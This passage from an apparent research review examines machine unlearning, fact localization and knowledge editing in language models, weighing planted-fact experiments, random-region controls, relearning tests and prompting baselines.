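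An unlearning method can look good simply because the researchers stopped it early, before it had done much damage, or late, when it had forgotten a lot. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the whole trade-off. They began with

extraction strength = 1 − (shortest sufficient prefix / length of the answer)

where the shortest sufficient prefix is how much of the answer the model has to see before it completes the rest correctly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.75. A good result is low extraction strength on the facts to forget and high extraction strength on the others. They then blended the weights from before and after unlearning in steps of 5%, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and took the area under the curve. A larger area means that the model loses less of what it should keep for a given amount of forgetting.

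Their other measure holds the amount of damage constant by reporting TOFU's forgetting score at the blend where the model's general usefulness has dropped to 95% of its original value. This score compares the model statistically with one that never learned the facts. It is negative, and values nearer zero mean a closer match.

Before planting any facts, Lee and colleagues tested three existing localization methods on models that had learned all the facts in the ordinary way. Each method chose 10% of the value vectors, and the researchers trained only those. The results for randomly chosen vectors are averages over three draws.

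| Choice of value vectors | LLaMA, area | LLaMA, forgetting score | OLMo2, area | OLMo2, forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in every column. In LLaMA, their lead over WAGLE in area was smaller than the standard deviation of the random draws (0.005), so it may be due to chance. In OLMo2, the smallest lead was 0.040 and the standard deviation was 0.001. Three further tests used, respectively, 5% of the vectors, a different unlearning method, and individual weights instead of vectors. WAGLE did slightly better than random on area in two of these tests, but its forgetting score was worse than random in all three.

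The learning rates suggest that the vectors chosen by Activations and WAGLE had more influence than random vectors on the answers the model was supposed to forget. Lee and colleagues chose each rate so that the model forgot nearly all of those answers, and the random vectors needed a rate six times as high. The diagnosed vectors presumably had more influence on the other answers too, since all the answers concern invented authors and have the same format. That would explain why they brought no better trade-off.

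### Forgetting at the true location

These results could still mean that the localization methods had missed the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the facts:

1. They trained all the weights on the facts to keep. The resulting model has never seen the facts to forget, so it is what perfect unlearning should recover.
2. They drew 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the facts to forget. This is the true region.
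3. They drew another 10% from the remaining vectors as a random region.
4. Starting from the same model, they ran the same unlearning procedure once in the true region and once in the random region.

The tests used five random seeds and four unlearning objectives. WGA and NPO make the old answers less probable, DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know", and RMU disrupts the model's internal states as it processes the questions. The table gives the area under the curve.

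| Model | Objective | True region | Random region | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 |
| OLMo2-7B | WGA | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.64 |
| OLMo2-7B | NPO | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.52 |
| OLMo2-7B | DPO | 0.568 | 0.561 | 0.36 |
| OLMo2-7B | RMU | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.62 |

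The true region did better than the random region in four of the eight rows and worse in the other four. On the forgetting score, it did better in five of eight comparisons, and again no p-value was below 0.3. A smaller test on invented personal records gave areas of 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

The p-values are weak evidence for a tie. Lee and colleagues computed the p-values for the area by randomly swapping points between the two curves, but the points on each curve aren't independent, because they are all blends of the same two models. A large p-value also doesn't establish equality. The spread between seeds is more informative. Pairing the two regions drawn with the same seed gives a rough 95% confidence interval whose upper limit for the true region's advantage is about 0.035 in one row (LLaMA with WGA) and roughly 0.02 or less in the others. Changing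 the objective moved the area by up to 0.2, so knowing the true location helped much less than a better objective would, if it helped at all.

Unlearning was far from perfect in either region. The best forgetting score was −8.56, so TOFU's test could still easily distinguish the model from one that had never learned the facts. An objective that came closer to perfect forgetting might reveal a difference between the regions.

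Lee and colleagues suspected something similar, since none of the four objectives specifies what the value vectors should become. They therefore ran a more direct test on LLaMA. They trained each region to make every layer's MLP output match the step 1 model's, rather than penalising the old answers. Three random regions reproduced these outputs about as well as the true region did.

Planting changes the output of an MLP by Σ m_i Δv_i, summed over the true region, where Δv_i is the change in each value vector. To cancel the planted answers, training in the random region only has to find changes whose sum is close to the negative of this change on the training texts. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the random region has about 1,400 value vectors per layer, or 188 million weights in all, with which to cancel the effect of 400 answers. An intervention with this many trainable weights can succeed in the wrong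 place, as can Wang and Veitch's much smaller trained edits to attention heads.

The true region has an advantage in principle, because restoring its old value vectors would cancel the planted change on every text, including texts not used in training. A random region can only approximate this, and the approximation might fail on unfamiliar texts or after further training. Lee and colleagues did not train the models further to see whether the facts came back.

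### LACUNA: personal data planted in single weights

Boglioni and colleagues tested this in LACUNA, a pair of models with planted personal data. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups. They chose individual weights rather than whole value vectors, from all but the last two layers. They then continued pretraining a 1B and a 7B OLMo model on a mix of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text updated all the weights, while text about a person updated only the weights of that person's group.

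Three groups held the profiles to forget and three held those to keep. The researchers tested four kinds of information (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number), using only profiles whose information the model could recall.

They measured precision by how well the changes unlearning made to each weight separate the weights holding the facts to forget from all the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They computed several versions of this score and used the best one for each method. The methods were AlphaEdit, which descends from ROME and MEMIT; MemFlex, which selects parts of the model by their gradients; and SimNPO, which updates all the weights. For comparison, they built an oracle that could change only the weights holding the facts to forget. The table shows the results for email addresses. The "match" columns give the share of tokens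 in the model's answers that agree with the true ones, and the last column gives the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Method | Precision | Match, facts to forget | Match, facts to keep | Change on MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
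| 1B | Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B | Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

The existing methods were close to chance on the other kinds of information too, where SimNPO never exceeded 0.516. For AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the test's design almost guarantees such a score. These methods choose whole matrices or modules, and the planted weights are scattered evenly through all of them, so no choice could be much better than another. Restricting the measurement to the modules that the methods had edited did not improve their scores, which shows that they didn't single out the planted weights within a module, but neither method was built to do that. Boglioni and colleagues take the near-chance results as evidence that current methods are highly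 imprecise, but the scores don't show whether AlphaEdit or MemFlex would find a fact that was concentrated in a few layers.

The oracle's high precision is equally uninformative, because it could not change any other weights, so the methods have to be compared by how the models behaved. The oracle was clearly the best method for email addresses in the 1B model. In the 7B model, MemFlex equalled it on all three behavioural measures in the table with a precision of 0.500, so accurate targeting wasn't necessary for the model to stop giving the addresses. However, MemFlex did more damage that these measures didn't show. After its edits, the model assigned almost zero probability to the answers it should keep, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

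### Bringing the facts back

To test whether the facts were gone, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained each model to answer questions about other people's personal data. They then asked it about the 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten, made 200 attempts in all, and counted each person whose information appeared at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the profiles, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest.

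On the numerical information, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. For phone numbers in the 7B model, even MemFlex leaked nothing. Email addresses may be a special case because they are more predictable than licence numbers. If an address contains the person's name, a model can sometimes guess it without having stored it, and repeated attempts make a lucky guess more likely. Asking the same questions of a model that had never seen the profiles would show how many leaks to expect from guessing. Guessing alone wouldn't explain why the oracle leaked less than SimNPO, but it makes the counts harder to interpret.

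The comparison also lacks the control that would isolate location. The oracle uses an objective called gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the facts to forget and lowers it on the facts to keep. MemFlex combines the same two goals in the modules it selects, but it weights them differently, and the researchers ran it for 20 passes through the data instead of 200. Its greater leakage of email addresses therefore can't be put down to location alone. Boglioni and colleagues report no run with the oracle's objective and settings on a random set of weights, or on all the weights. The oracle's advantage could come from at least three sources:

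- It changed the right weights.
- It changed only about 15% of the eligible weights, and freezing the rest may limit the damage whichever ones they are.
- The oracle's objective and settings may simply have suited these models better than those of the other methods.

The missing control would be simple to add. The six groups use 30% of the eligible weights, so the researchers could draw a random 15% from the remaining 70%, tune gradient difference separately for those weights, and repeat the attack. If the facts came back much more easily than they do with the oracle, that would be strong evidence that location matters for lasting removal.

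### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The two studies are compatible if the location of training affects how permanent the forgetting is but has little effect on the answers immediately afterwards. Lee and colleagues measured only the immediate trade-off, with the same objective in both regions, and found a tie. Training in the wrong region may suppress a fact while leaving the weights where it was planted intact, and further training could then undo the suppression. This explanation fits Guo and colleagues' finding that edits to the components that look up facts also resisted relearning. An obvious test is to try to restore the facts in Lee and colleagues' models, which differ only in the location of training.

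How the models stored the facts to keep may also matter. Lee and colleagues trained all the weights on those facts, so they were spread through both the true region and the random region. Updating the true region could therefore damage them as easily as updating the random one. In LACUNA, the profiles to keep had their own weights, which the oracle could not change.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, provide evidence that such separation helps. They trained six small models on Wikipedia and, for a varying share of the training, let biology articles update only a small set of heads and neurons. They then applied three unlearning methods that used no information about those components. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about four times less damage to other knowledge in the models that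 separated biology most. For the third, the difference was only 1.3-fold, within the range of error. Wybitul and colleagues note that the training procedure may have changed more than the separation. Still, an unlearning method can evidently benefit from facts being stored apart without using their location.

Random choices also fare differently on the two datasets. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of choosing value vectors, one of them random. On a dataset derived from TOFU, random choice came third with both NPO and SimNPO, in agreement with Lee and colleagues. On LACUNA's 7B model, it came ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO. So the choice of value vectors matters in LACUNA, even though nearly all of them contain about the same share of planted weights. The better methods can't have done better by finding vectors with more planted weights, though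 training may have changed the planted weights in some vectors more than in others. The ranking also depended on the objective, since the method that came first with NPO came eighth with SimNPO. This is hard to explain if the rankings reflect only where the facts are.

Qian and colleagues planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA add-on, and their localization method distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. They then removed 36 facts by intervening in each place. Updating the LoRA add-on worked better for 35 of them, and the better place to intervene matched the place where the fact was stored in only 17 cases. If half of the facts were in each place, as the paired design suggests, the number of matches had to be either 17 or 19 given that result, so the low number isn't evidence that location is irrelevant. The experiment shows that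 one kind of intervention was better almost regardless of where the fact was. Unlike Lee and colleagues' test, it doesn't compare the true location with a random location of the same kind.

### How closely planted facts resemble ordinary ones

A researcher who plants a fact knows which weights changed when the model learned it, but other steps of recall depend on components outside those weights. Training a random region can block recall at any of these steps. Even in the best-controlled test, "the true location" therefore covers only some of the weights that recall depends on.

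Models also seem to have difficulty storing facts in so few weights. In LACUNA, neither model memorised enough of the personal data when each group had 1% or 2% of the weights. Even with 5%, they memorised less than models trained without the restriction. Lee and colleagues chose 10% of the value vectors because training then worked about as well as training all the weights. Ordinary training may concentrate facts in certain layers, as the usual account of recall suggests, whereas the weights used for planted facts are spread at random over nearly the whole model. A localization method designed to exploit that concentration is at a disadvantage on planted facts. But a fact trained into a few weights while the others stay frozen may leave an unusually clear trace, which would make localization look easier than it is.

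LACUNA is closer to ordinary learning than the other tests in one respect, because its models were trained on the personal data in many forms, such as articles, forum posts and reviews, mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary text. Chang and colleagues trained each model on a single sentence, and Lee and colleagues on a few hundred questions and answers.

The larger gap is between removing a fact and repairing its recall. Interfering at any of many points in a model can stop an answer, but a repair has to produce a particular answer. That should be harder to do from the wrong place unless the training supplies the answer. Lee and colleagues' attempt to match an earlier model's outputs comes closest to a repair because it restores a previous state, but its training supplies the outputs to be restored.

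To test repairs directly, researchers could take a fact that a model recalls correctly, train a false answer over it by changing only a known set of weights, and then try to restore the true answer with an intervention that doesn't supply that answer, such as weakening the value vectors in one region. If this worked in the region where the false answer was planted and failed in matched random regions, a successful repair would be good evidence for a diagnosis, at least for errors planted this way.

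## Outcomes on which the choice of location matters

Guo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B to say that basketball players play golf. In one run they changed only the MLPs they believed look up an athlete's sport, and in another they changed randomly chosen components. Both edits worked on the prompt format used in training, where the model still answered "basketball" for players left out of the training 3.5% of the time after the targeted edit and 1.8% after the random one. On multiple-choice questions, it chose basketball 25.7% of the time after the targeted edit and 83.9% after the random one, so testing only the trained format would have missed the effect of location.

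This is the strongest case so far for choosing a location by diagnosis, but it does not involve repairing failed recall. Guo and colleagues injected errors, and the later studies that bear on their result mostly removed facts.

### Why edits can tie on the trained prompt

On the usual account of recall, early MLPs look up an athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract it when it is needed to answer the prompt. Training on one prompt format can succeed by changing either step. If it changes the extraction, the old answer, such as "basketball", stays in the stream, and other attention heads may still extract it when the question is in a different format. The question's format should matter much less if training changes the lookup, because the old answer then never enters the stream.

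Other studies fit parts of this account. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's internal states before and after unlearning were very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. This suggests that unlearning mostly changed how the model turns stored information into an answer. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning in deep layers left the facts accessible in other languages. Unlearning in shallow layers removed them almost completely, but it also damaged the model's performance in languages left out of the training. *The Anatomy of an Edit* reports that successful edits promote the new answer mainly through attention in the middle-to-late layers.

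### Outcomes to choose before the comparison

A researcher comparing a targeted repair with random ones therefore needs outcomes beyond the trained prompt:

- A different question format, such as multiple choice. It helps to count both the old answer and the intended one, because a damaged model can lose the old answer without having learned the new one.
- Paraphrases. These are a milder test, since a rewording usually calls for the same answer in the same form and may rely on the same extraction components.
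- Neighbouring facts, which are similar to the edited ones but should stay the same.
- General ability, for instance on MMLU.
- What probes can still read. The researcher trains a probe on facts that the edit left alone, then checks whether it reads the old or the new answer from the activations on edited facts. This can't replace tests of the model's answers.
- Recovery after retraining. The researcher retrains the model on the old answers to some of the edited facts and tests it on the others. For a repair, the equivalent question is whether the corrected answer survives further training.

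Retraining can reveal differences between methods that initially perform equally well. In *RepSelect* (2026), several unlearning methods suppressed a harmful tendency about equally well, but retraining completely undid the effect of every method except the paper's own.

Choosing the outcomes in advance prevents a researcher from picking the favorable ones afterwards. Even if location had no effect, testing six independent outcomes at the 5% level each would produce at least one significant difference about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

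The best location can also depend on the outcome measured. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) found that unlearning in middle layers balanced forgetting and general ability well, while unlearning in later layers protected better against attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. Edit size can be a misleading guide to robustness. *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, a workshop abstract on research by Guo and colleagues, reports that automated localization methods needed smaller edits than manual ones but produced much less robust unlearning.

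### How to find the layers that look up a fact

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways of locating components. Output-based localization, which includes causal tracing, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues expected it to favour extraction components, which affect the answer most directly. Fact-lookup localization searches for the components that put the fact into the residual stream.

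For sports, they used 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. They trained probes at every layer to predict the athlete's sport and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so they used path patching there, which corrupts the connection between two components and measures the effect on the answer. They first found the heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer. They then measured how strongly each MLP influences the answer through those components, and kept the MLPs with the largest effects. In Gemma-2-9B, these were 11 of the 42 MLPs, in layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17.

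Finally, they trained only the chosen components to minimise

L = λ₁ L_new + λ₂ L_other + λ₃ L_text

where L_new is the loss on the false answers, L_other the loss on facts that should stay the same, and L_text the loss on ordinary text. Besides the size-matched random components and random MLPs, the controls included all MLPs and the whole model, which had more parameters to train.

### Results against random components

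The paper's first version (October 2024) gives exact figures for random components but has no random-MLP control. The table shows how often the model still gave the old answer, so lower is better. The sports edits are to Gemma-7B and the CounterFact edits to Gemma-2-9B. "MC" stands for multiple choice, and attribution patching is a fast approximation to output-based patching.

| Components trained | Basketball players, trained prompt | Basketball players, MC | 16 athletes, trained prompt | 16 athletes, MC | 16 CounterFact facts, trained prompt | 16 CounterFact facts, MC |
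|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 3.5% | 25.7% | 0.1% | 10.8% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Causal tracing | 2.8% | 86.6% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 0% | 48.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0% | 81.5% | 44.7% | 89.5% | 0% | 94.4% |
| Random components | 1.8% | 83.9% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 0% | 65.1% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 36.3% | 0.1% | 16.6% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Whole model | 0% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 15.5% | 0% | 41.1% |

For the 16 athletes, the random edit failed even on the trained prompt. It had hardly changed anything, so its 87.5% on multiple choice doesn't show that the edit was fragile. All the sports edits used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the random components.

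The CounterFact columns make a better comparison because every edit removed the old answer on the trained prompt. On multiple choice, the model stopped choosing the old answer in 70.5% of cases after the lookup edit and 34.9% after the random one. If random components stand in for a false diagnosis, that is a likelihood ratio of about 2. After the lookup edit, the model still chose the old answer 29.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The lookup edit's lead over training all MLPs is much less secure, since 9.5 points is only one or two facts out of 16.

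The ranking differs on other outcomes. On reworded CounterFact prompts, the old answer survived 3.2% of the time after the causal-tracing edit and 3.5% after the lookup edit, so testing only on paraphrases would not have revealed the 18.6-point gap on multiple choice. The random edit disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less than the lookup edit did. General ability hardly varied on CounterFact, but in the athlete experiment the model scored 61.1% on MMLU after the lookup edit, compared with 57.4% after training all MLPs and 57.3% after training the whole model.

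### Results after separate tuning, and against random MLPs

In a later version, Guo and colleagues edited 16 or 64 athletes or CounterFact facts in all three models. They tuned learning rates separately for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, using ordinary accuracy and not the harder tests. They reused the causal tracing settings for random components and the lookup-layer settings for random MLPs. This may have put both random baselines at a disadvantage, because the best rate depended heavily on the location. But all the edits did about equally well on the trained prompt, so the random edits still worked with the reused settings.

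For edits to single athletes, the lookup edits led by more than 40 points in how often the model chose the new answer on multiple-choice questions. For edits to a whole sport, most localizations roughly tied, and the lookup edits were only slightly ahead on multiple choice. In the first version, causal tracing had trailed far behind on this kind of task. Since the later version changed the tuning and averaged over more models and sports, the first version's large gap for basketball players may have depended on the model it used or on the shared learning rate.

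The 40-point lead comes from the main text, which mostly compares the lookup layers with causal tracing and the whole model. The appendix adds the random controls. On multiple choice, the lookup edits also did better than random MLPs in every editing task, including one that edited CounterFact facts in four successive batches. On paraphrases, they did better than all the controls in every task except the batch one, where random components did better.

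The retraining test is less favourable to the lookup layers than the main text suggests. Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested the other half. About 20% of the old answers came back after lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after causal-tracing edits. But according to the appendix, editing random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup layers. Causal tracing did badly even when restricted to MLPs. Much of the gap between 20% and 63% therefore seems to arise because the components identified by causal tracing are unusually poor places to edit.

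Retraining also distinguished between locations in only one kind of task. After whole-sport edits, every model recovered completely, since relearning "basketball" for half of the players is a good reason to give the same answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%. A pilot experiment can show whether a test is too easy or too hard to distinguish locations.

The probe results were similar. Probes in the early layers could still read the old sport almost perfectly after output-based edits, and read it least accurately after lookup edits. In Gemma-2-9B, however, editing random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model gave results close to those from editing the lookup layers. This outcome also overlaps with the diagnosis, because Guo and colleagues had picked the sports layers by where probes begin to detect the sport. Training those layers to represent another sport should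 change what the probes read, whether or not the model depends on that signal.

In another test, Guo and colleagues limited the size of the edit by learning which weights to set to zero instead of adjusting weights. Lookup edits were still more robust when the number of removed weights was equal. They also argue that output-based methods concentrate on extraction, but for CounterFact this is only weakly visible in the MLPs. When causal tracing had removed about six million weights, these included 0.15% of the weights in extraction MLPs and 0.13% of those in lookup MLPs.

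### How far the result supports a diagnosis

These experiments are good evidence that some diagnoses are better than others. Lookup and causal tracing selected equal numbers of parameters, but their edits generalised very differently to new question formats. The advantage over random MLPs on multiple choice is evidence that the choice of MLPs also mattered, though the evidence from retraining and probing is weaker.

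Guo and colleagues chose the winning layers by hand, and another researcher might have chosen differently. They judged where the probes' accuracy was rising steeply enough and where to set the cut-off for path patching. They also left out attention heads that affected the representation of the sport, because earlier research had attributed lookup mainly to MLPs.

Randomly chosen MLPs are scattered through the model, whereas the sports lookup layers are adjacent and early. Gemma-7B has 28 layers, so it has 23 bands of six adjacent MLPs. Editing each band would show whether layers 2 to 7 work better than other bands or whether most early bands work equally well. If layers 2 to 7 gave the best result, the permutation p-value would be 1/23, or about 0.04.

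Results from injecting false facts don't show that lookup layers are the best place for a repair, because injection replaces an answer that the model already retrieves. In extraction failures like those Yu and colleagues described, the lookup layers are working and the repair belongs in later layers. A model with this kind of failure might already answer correctly in another format, which researchers can check before they intervene.

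### Later tests and challenges

No later study has repeated the whole comparison of lookup layers with random MLPs, but several test related claims. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training 800 components of Mistral-7B selected by an output-based method with training 800 random ones that had the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices. On arithmetic, training either set worked better than training the whole model, but the selected set had no substantial advantage over the random one. On unlearning biology, the selected set scored 0.736 for forgetting and the random set 0.716, with accuracies of 0.457 and 0.441 on a separate task.

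They explain the small differences by showing that training changes which components matter, especially in attention, so a diagnosis made before training becomes outdated. Factual tasks rely more on MLPs, whose roles change less. This challenges targeted training in general, but it doesn't contradict the result for lookup layers. That is because the diagnosis was based on outputs and the main measures were task accuracy, on which Guo and colleagues also found few differences.

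Other studies disagree about the best depth. *KUDA* (2026) found a better balance of forgetting and general ability in layers where causal tracing scored MLPs highly than in layers where it scored attention highly. In *Less is More* (2026), which used a different unlearning method on LLaMA3.2-1B, the last one or two layers gave the best trade-off. *TULIP* (2026) chose a layer separately for each input and improved every unlearning method it tested, mostly by preserving general ability. This differs from Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing individual facts didn't help with editing. But *TULIP* compared its version of each method only with the original, in a single run, so a randomly chosen intermediate layer might have helped too.

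The most striking advantage over random layers comes from *Where Identity Lives*, in which Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) removed facts about people from models that process images and text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they used causal tracing to choose seven of the 28 MLP layers to train. Accuracy on questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 84.0% to 50.0%, while accuracy on questions about other people fell only from 83.4% to 76.8%. When they trained random layers instead, both figures fell to 0.7%. If only forgetting had been measured, the random layers would have scored much better, even though training them ruined the model.

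Such a collapse may reflect the settings more than the location. Ko and colleagues excluded the first two layers from the diagnosed set. A set of seven drawn at random from all 28 would contain at least one of those two layers 44% of the time, and changing early layers could disrupt everything after them. Weaker training of the random set might also have made the model forget less and retain more. The layers ranked in the middle by causal tracing are a more useful comparison because changing them left the model working. They did worse than the top-ranked layers at both forgetting and retaining, with 66.0% for the people to forget and 72.3% for the others.

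Ko and colleagues also retrained their models on some of the forgotten people. Accuracy on the others rose by 2.3 points on average with their full method and by 8.7 points with a standard unlearning method applied to the whole model. Boglioni and colleagues likewise found that facts removed from their known location were harder to recover, but neither study ran the retraining test on random locations. Ko and colleagues' full method also trains the model to keep describing things like clothing and hair correctly, so its resistance to retraining may not come from the choice of layers.

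## Comparing with prompting and light fine-tuning

A repair can outperform random components and still be a poor way to correct a model, so researchers also compare repairs with prompting and light fine-tuning. In the main tests on factual questions, a prompt with example answers did better than steering, and a prompt that stated the correct fact did better than ROME or MEMIT. Fine-tuning did badly in early editing papers, largely because of how researchers ran it. It now matches or beats the specialised editing methods on most measures when it is run properly.

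### Making the baselines fair

The baseline should get the same information as the repair. Prompts can supply very different amounts, as the question about the country of Dupin's creator shows:

- A plain instruction asks the model to answer accurately and to admit when it doesn't know. It supplies no facts or examples, so any repair worth using should beat it.
- Few-shot examples are other questions with their correct answers. They are a fair match for steering vectors computed from the same answers.
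- Step-by-step reasoning has the model name the detective's creator first and then the creator's country. This adds no facts, but it gives the model more computation, as back-patching does.
- The correct fact in context tells the model that Dupin's creator, Poe, was American. This gives the answer away, so it is fair only against repairs that also receive the answer, such as ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning on the corrected fact.

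Some repairs fall between these. The output inserted in the Dupin repair came from a question that named Poe, so the matching prompt would name Poe but not his country. That prompt should correct nearly all the errors, because the model could already answer both halves of each question.

A steering method often uses labelled examples to choose the components, compute the vectors and set the strength. The prompting or fine-tuning baseline should get all of these examples, not just the ones used to compute the vectors.

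Researchers should also tune the baseline as much as the repair and test both on the same held-out questions, as with random components. If they try 20 combinations of heads and strengths for the repair, they should try 20 versions of the baseline on the same validation questions, perhaps varying the prompt's wording or the learning rate.

The test questions should again include some that the model first answered correctly, since prompts can also make correct answers worse. For example, an instruction to admit ignorance may turn a correct but hesitant answer into a refusal. Scoring can also favour one method. Step-by-step answers are long and mention many names, so a scorer that accepts the right name anywhere in the text will mark too many of them correct.

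It also helps to test the repair and the prompt together. If adding the repair to a good prompt doesn't improve the results, the repair has little practical value for anyone who can write such a prompt.

### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues compared ITI with few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning on TruthfulQA. LLaMA-7B's prompt could fit only a limited number of examples, so they gave every method the same 5% of the questions, about 41. They fine-tuned all the weights to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. They alternated this with training on ordinary web text, because training on the answers alone made the model much worse at predicting such text.

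The table shows their results, averaged over three runs. The informativeness column comes from dividing the combined score by truthfulness, so it is approximate.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined score | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.6% | 97% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.1% | 77% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| ITI | 49.1% | 89% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
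| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 100% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5% | 96% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

ITI and the few-shot prompt made the answers about equally truthful. The prompt scored six points higher on the combined measure because ITI more often led the model to give evasive, uninformative answers. Li, Patel and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment". They had also chosen ITI's number of heads and steering strength in an earlier search on 81 questions, which may have given it a slight advantage over the prompt.

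The examples raised multiple-choice accuracy by 6.8 points, while ITI raised it by only 0.2. Combining ITI with the prompt left the multiple-choice score unchanged and raised the combined score by 1.9 points, a gain that could well be chance on a test of 817 questions.

The weak result for fine-tuning seems to reflect this kind of training. Because of that result, Yin and colleagues trained their vectors for TruthfulQA on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Training on such pairs also let Wang and Veitch far outperform ITI, though they used much more of the data. The choice of training objective matters a great deal, and a researcher who reports only the 36.1% would miss this and conclude that fine-tuning can't make a model truthful.

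ITI did much better on models that already followed instructions. With more of the data, it raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA. Those tests had no few-shot baseline, and prompts may also work better in models trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear whether ITI would have beaten a good prompt.

The vectors from TruthfulQA also helped a little on questions closer to ordinary recall. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. For the first two, the model only had to assign a higher probability to the true answer than to a false one that GPT-4 had written. Here too, it would be informative to put the 41 TruthfulQA examples in a prompt before the same questions and see whether their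 benefit carries over as well as that of the vectors.

Newer steering methods don't always make answers less informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17% while more than 96% of its answers stayed informative. That is a better trade-off than ITI's, but the method still has to be compared with prompting to show that it is useful. *TRACESTEER* (2026), which steers diffusion language models, uses few-shot prompting as one of its baselines to test whether examples alone make answers more factual.

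### Correcting answers that the model got wrong

The standard editing datasets are not limited to questions the model gets wrong before editing. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in three of these datasets, Llama2-7B already answered 37% to 61% of the questions correctly. They therefore built HalluEditBench, which contains only questions that the model under test gets wrong.

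They took facts from Wikidata, dropped those with more than one correct answer, and turned the rest into questions for Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then sampled about 2,000 wrong answers from each model. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling could not make an error disappear the second time.

Every method in the comparison received the correct answer. In-context editing stated it in the prompt, LoRA trained an add-on to produce it, and ROME and MEMIT wrote it into layers chosen by causal tracing. Two other kinds of fine-tuning, FT-L and FT-M, also trained only a traced layer, so they were not untargeted baselines. If ROME beats FT-M, it has a better way of writing to the layer, but the result doesn't show whether the layer was well chosen.

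In-context editing corrected the most answers of the six methods ranked here, followed by LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L. Huang and colleagues report that this order broadly held across the three models. The two untargeted baselines, in-context editing and LoRA, therefore beat the two targeted edits, ROME and MEMIT. Only GRACE, which leaves the weights alone and looks up corrections in a separate memory, outperformed in-context editing. Some of these differences did not show up on older datasets. FT-M scored almost 100% on those datasets but corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

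In-context editing had a larger advantage when Huang and colleagues reworded the questions, reversed them, or turned them into yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. It was the only method that improved the answers more than slightly, and several others made them worse. GRACE, the best method on the original wording, did worse than the unedited model on every one of these forms. On questions that needed up to six steps of reasoning, in-context editing helped slightly at best, and most other methods lowered accuracy.

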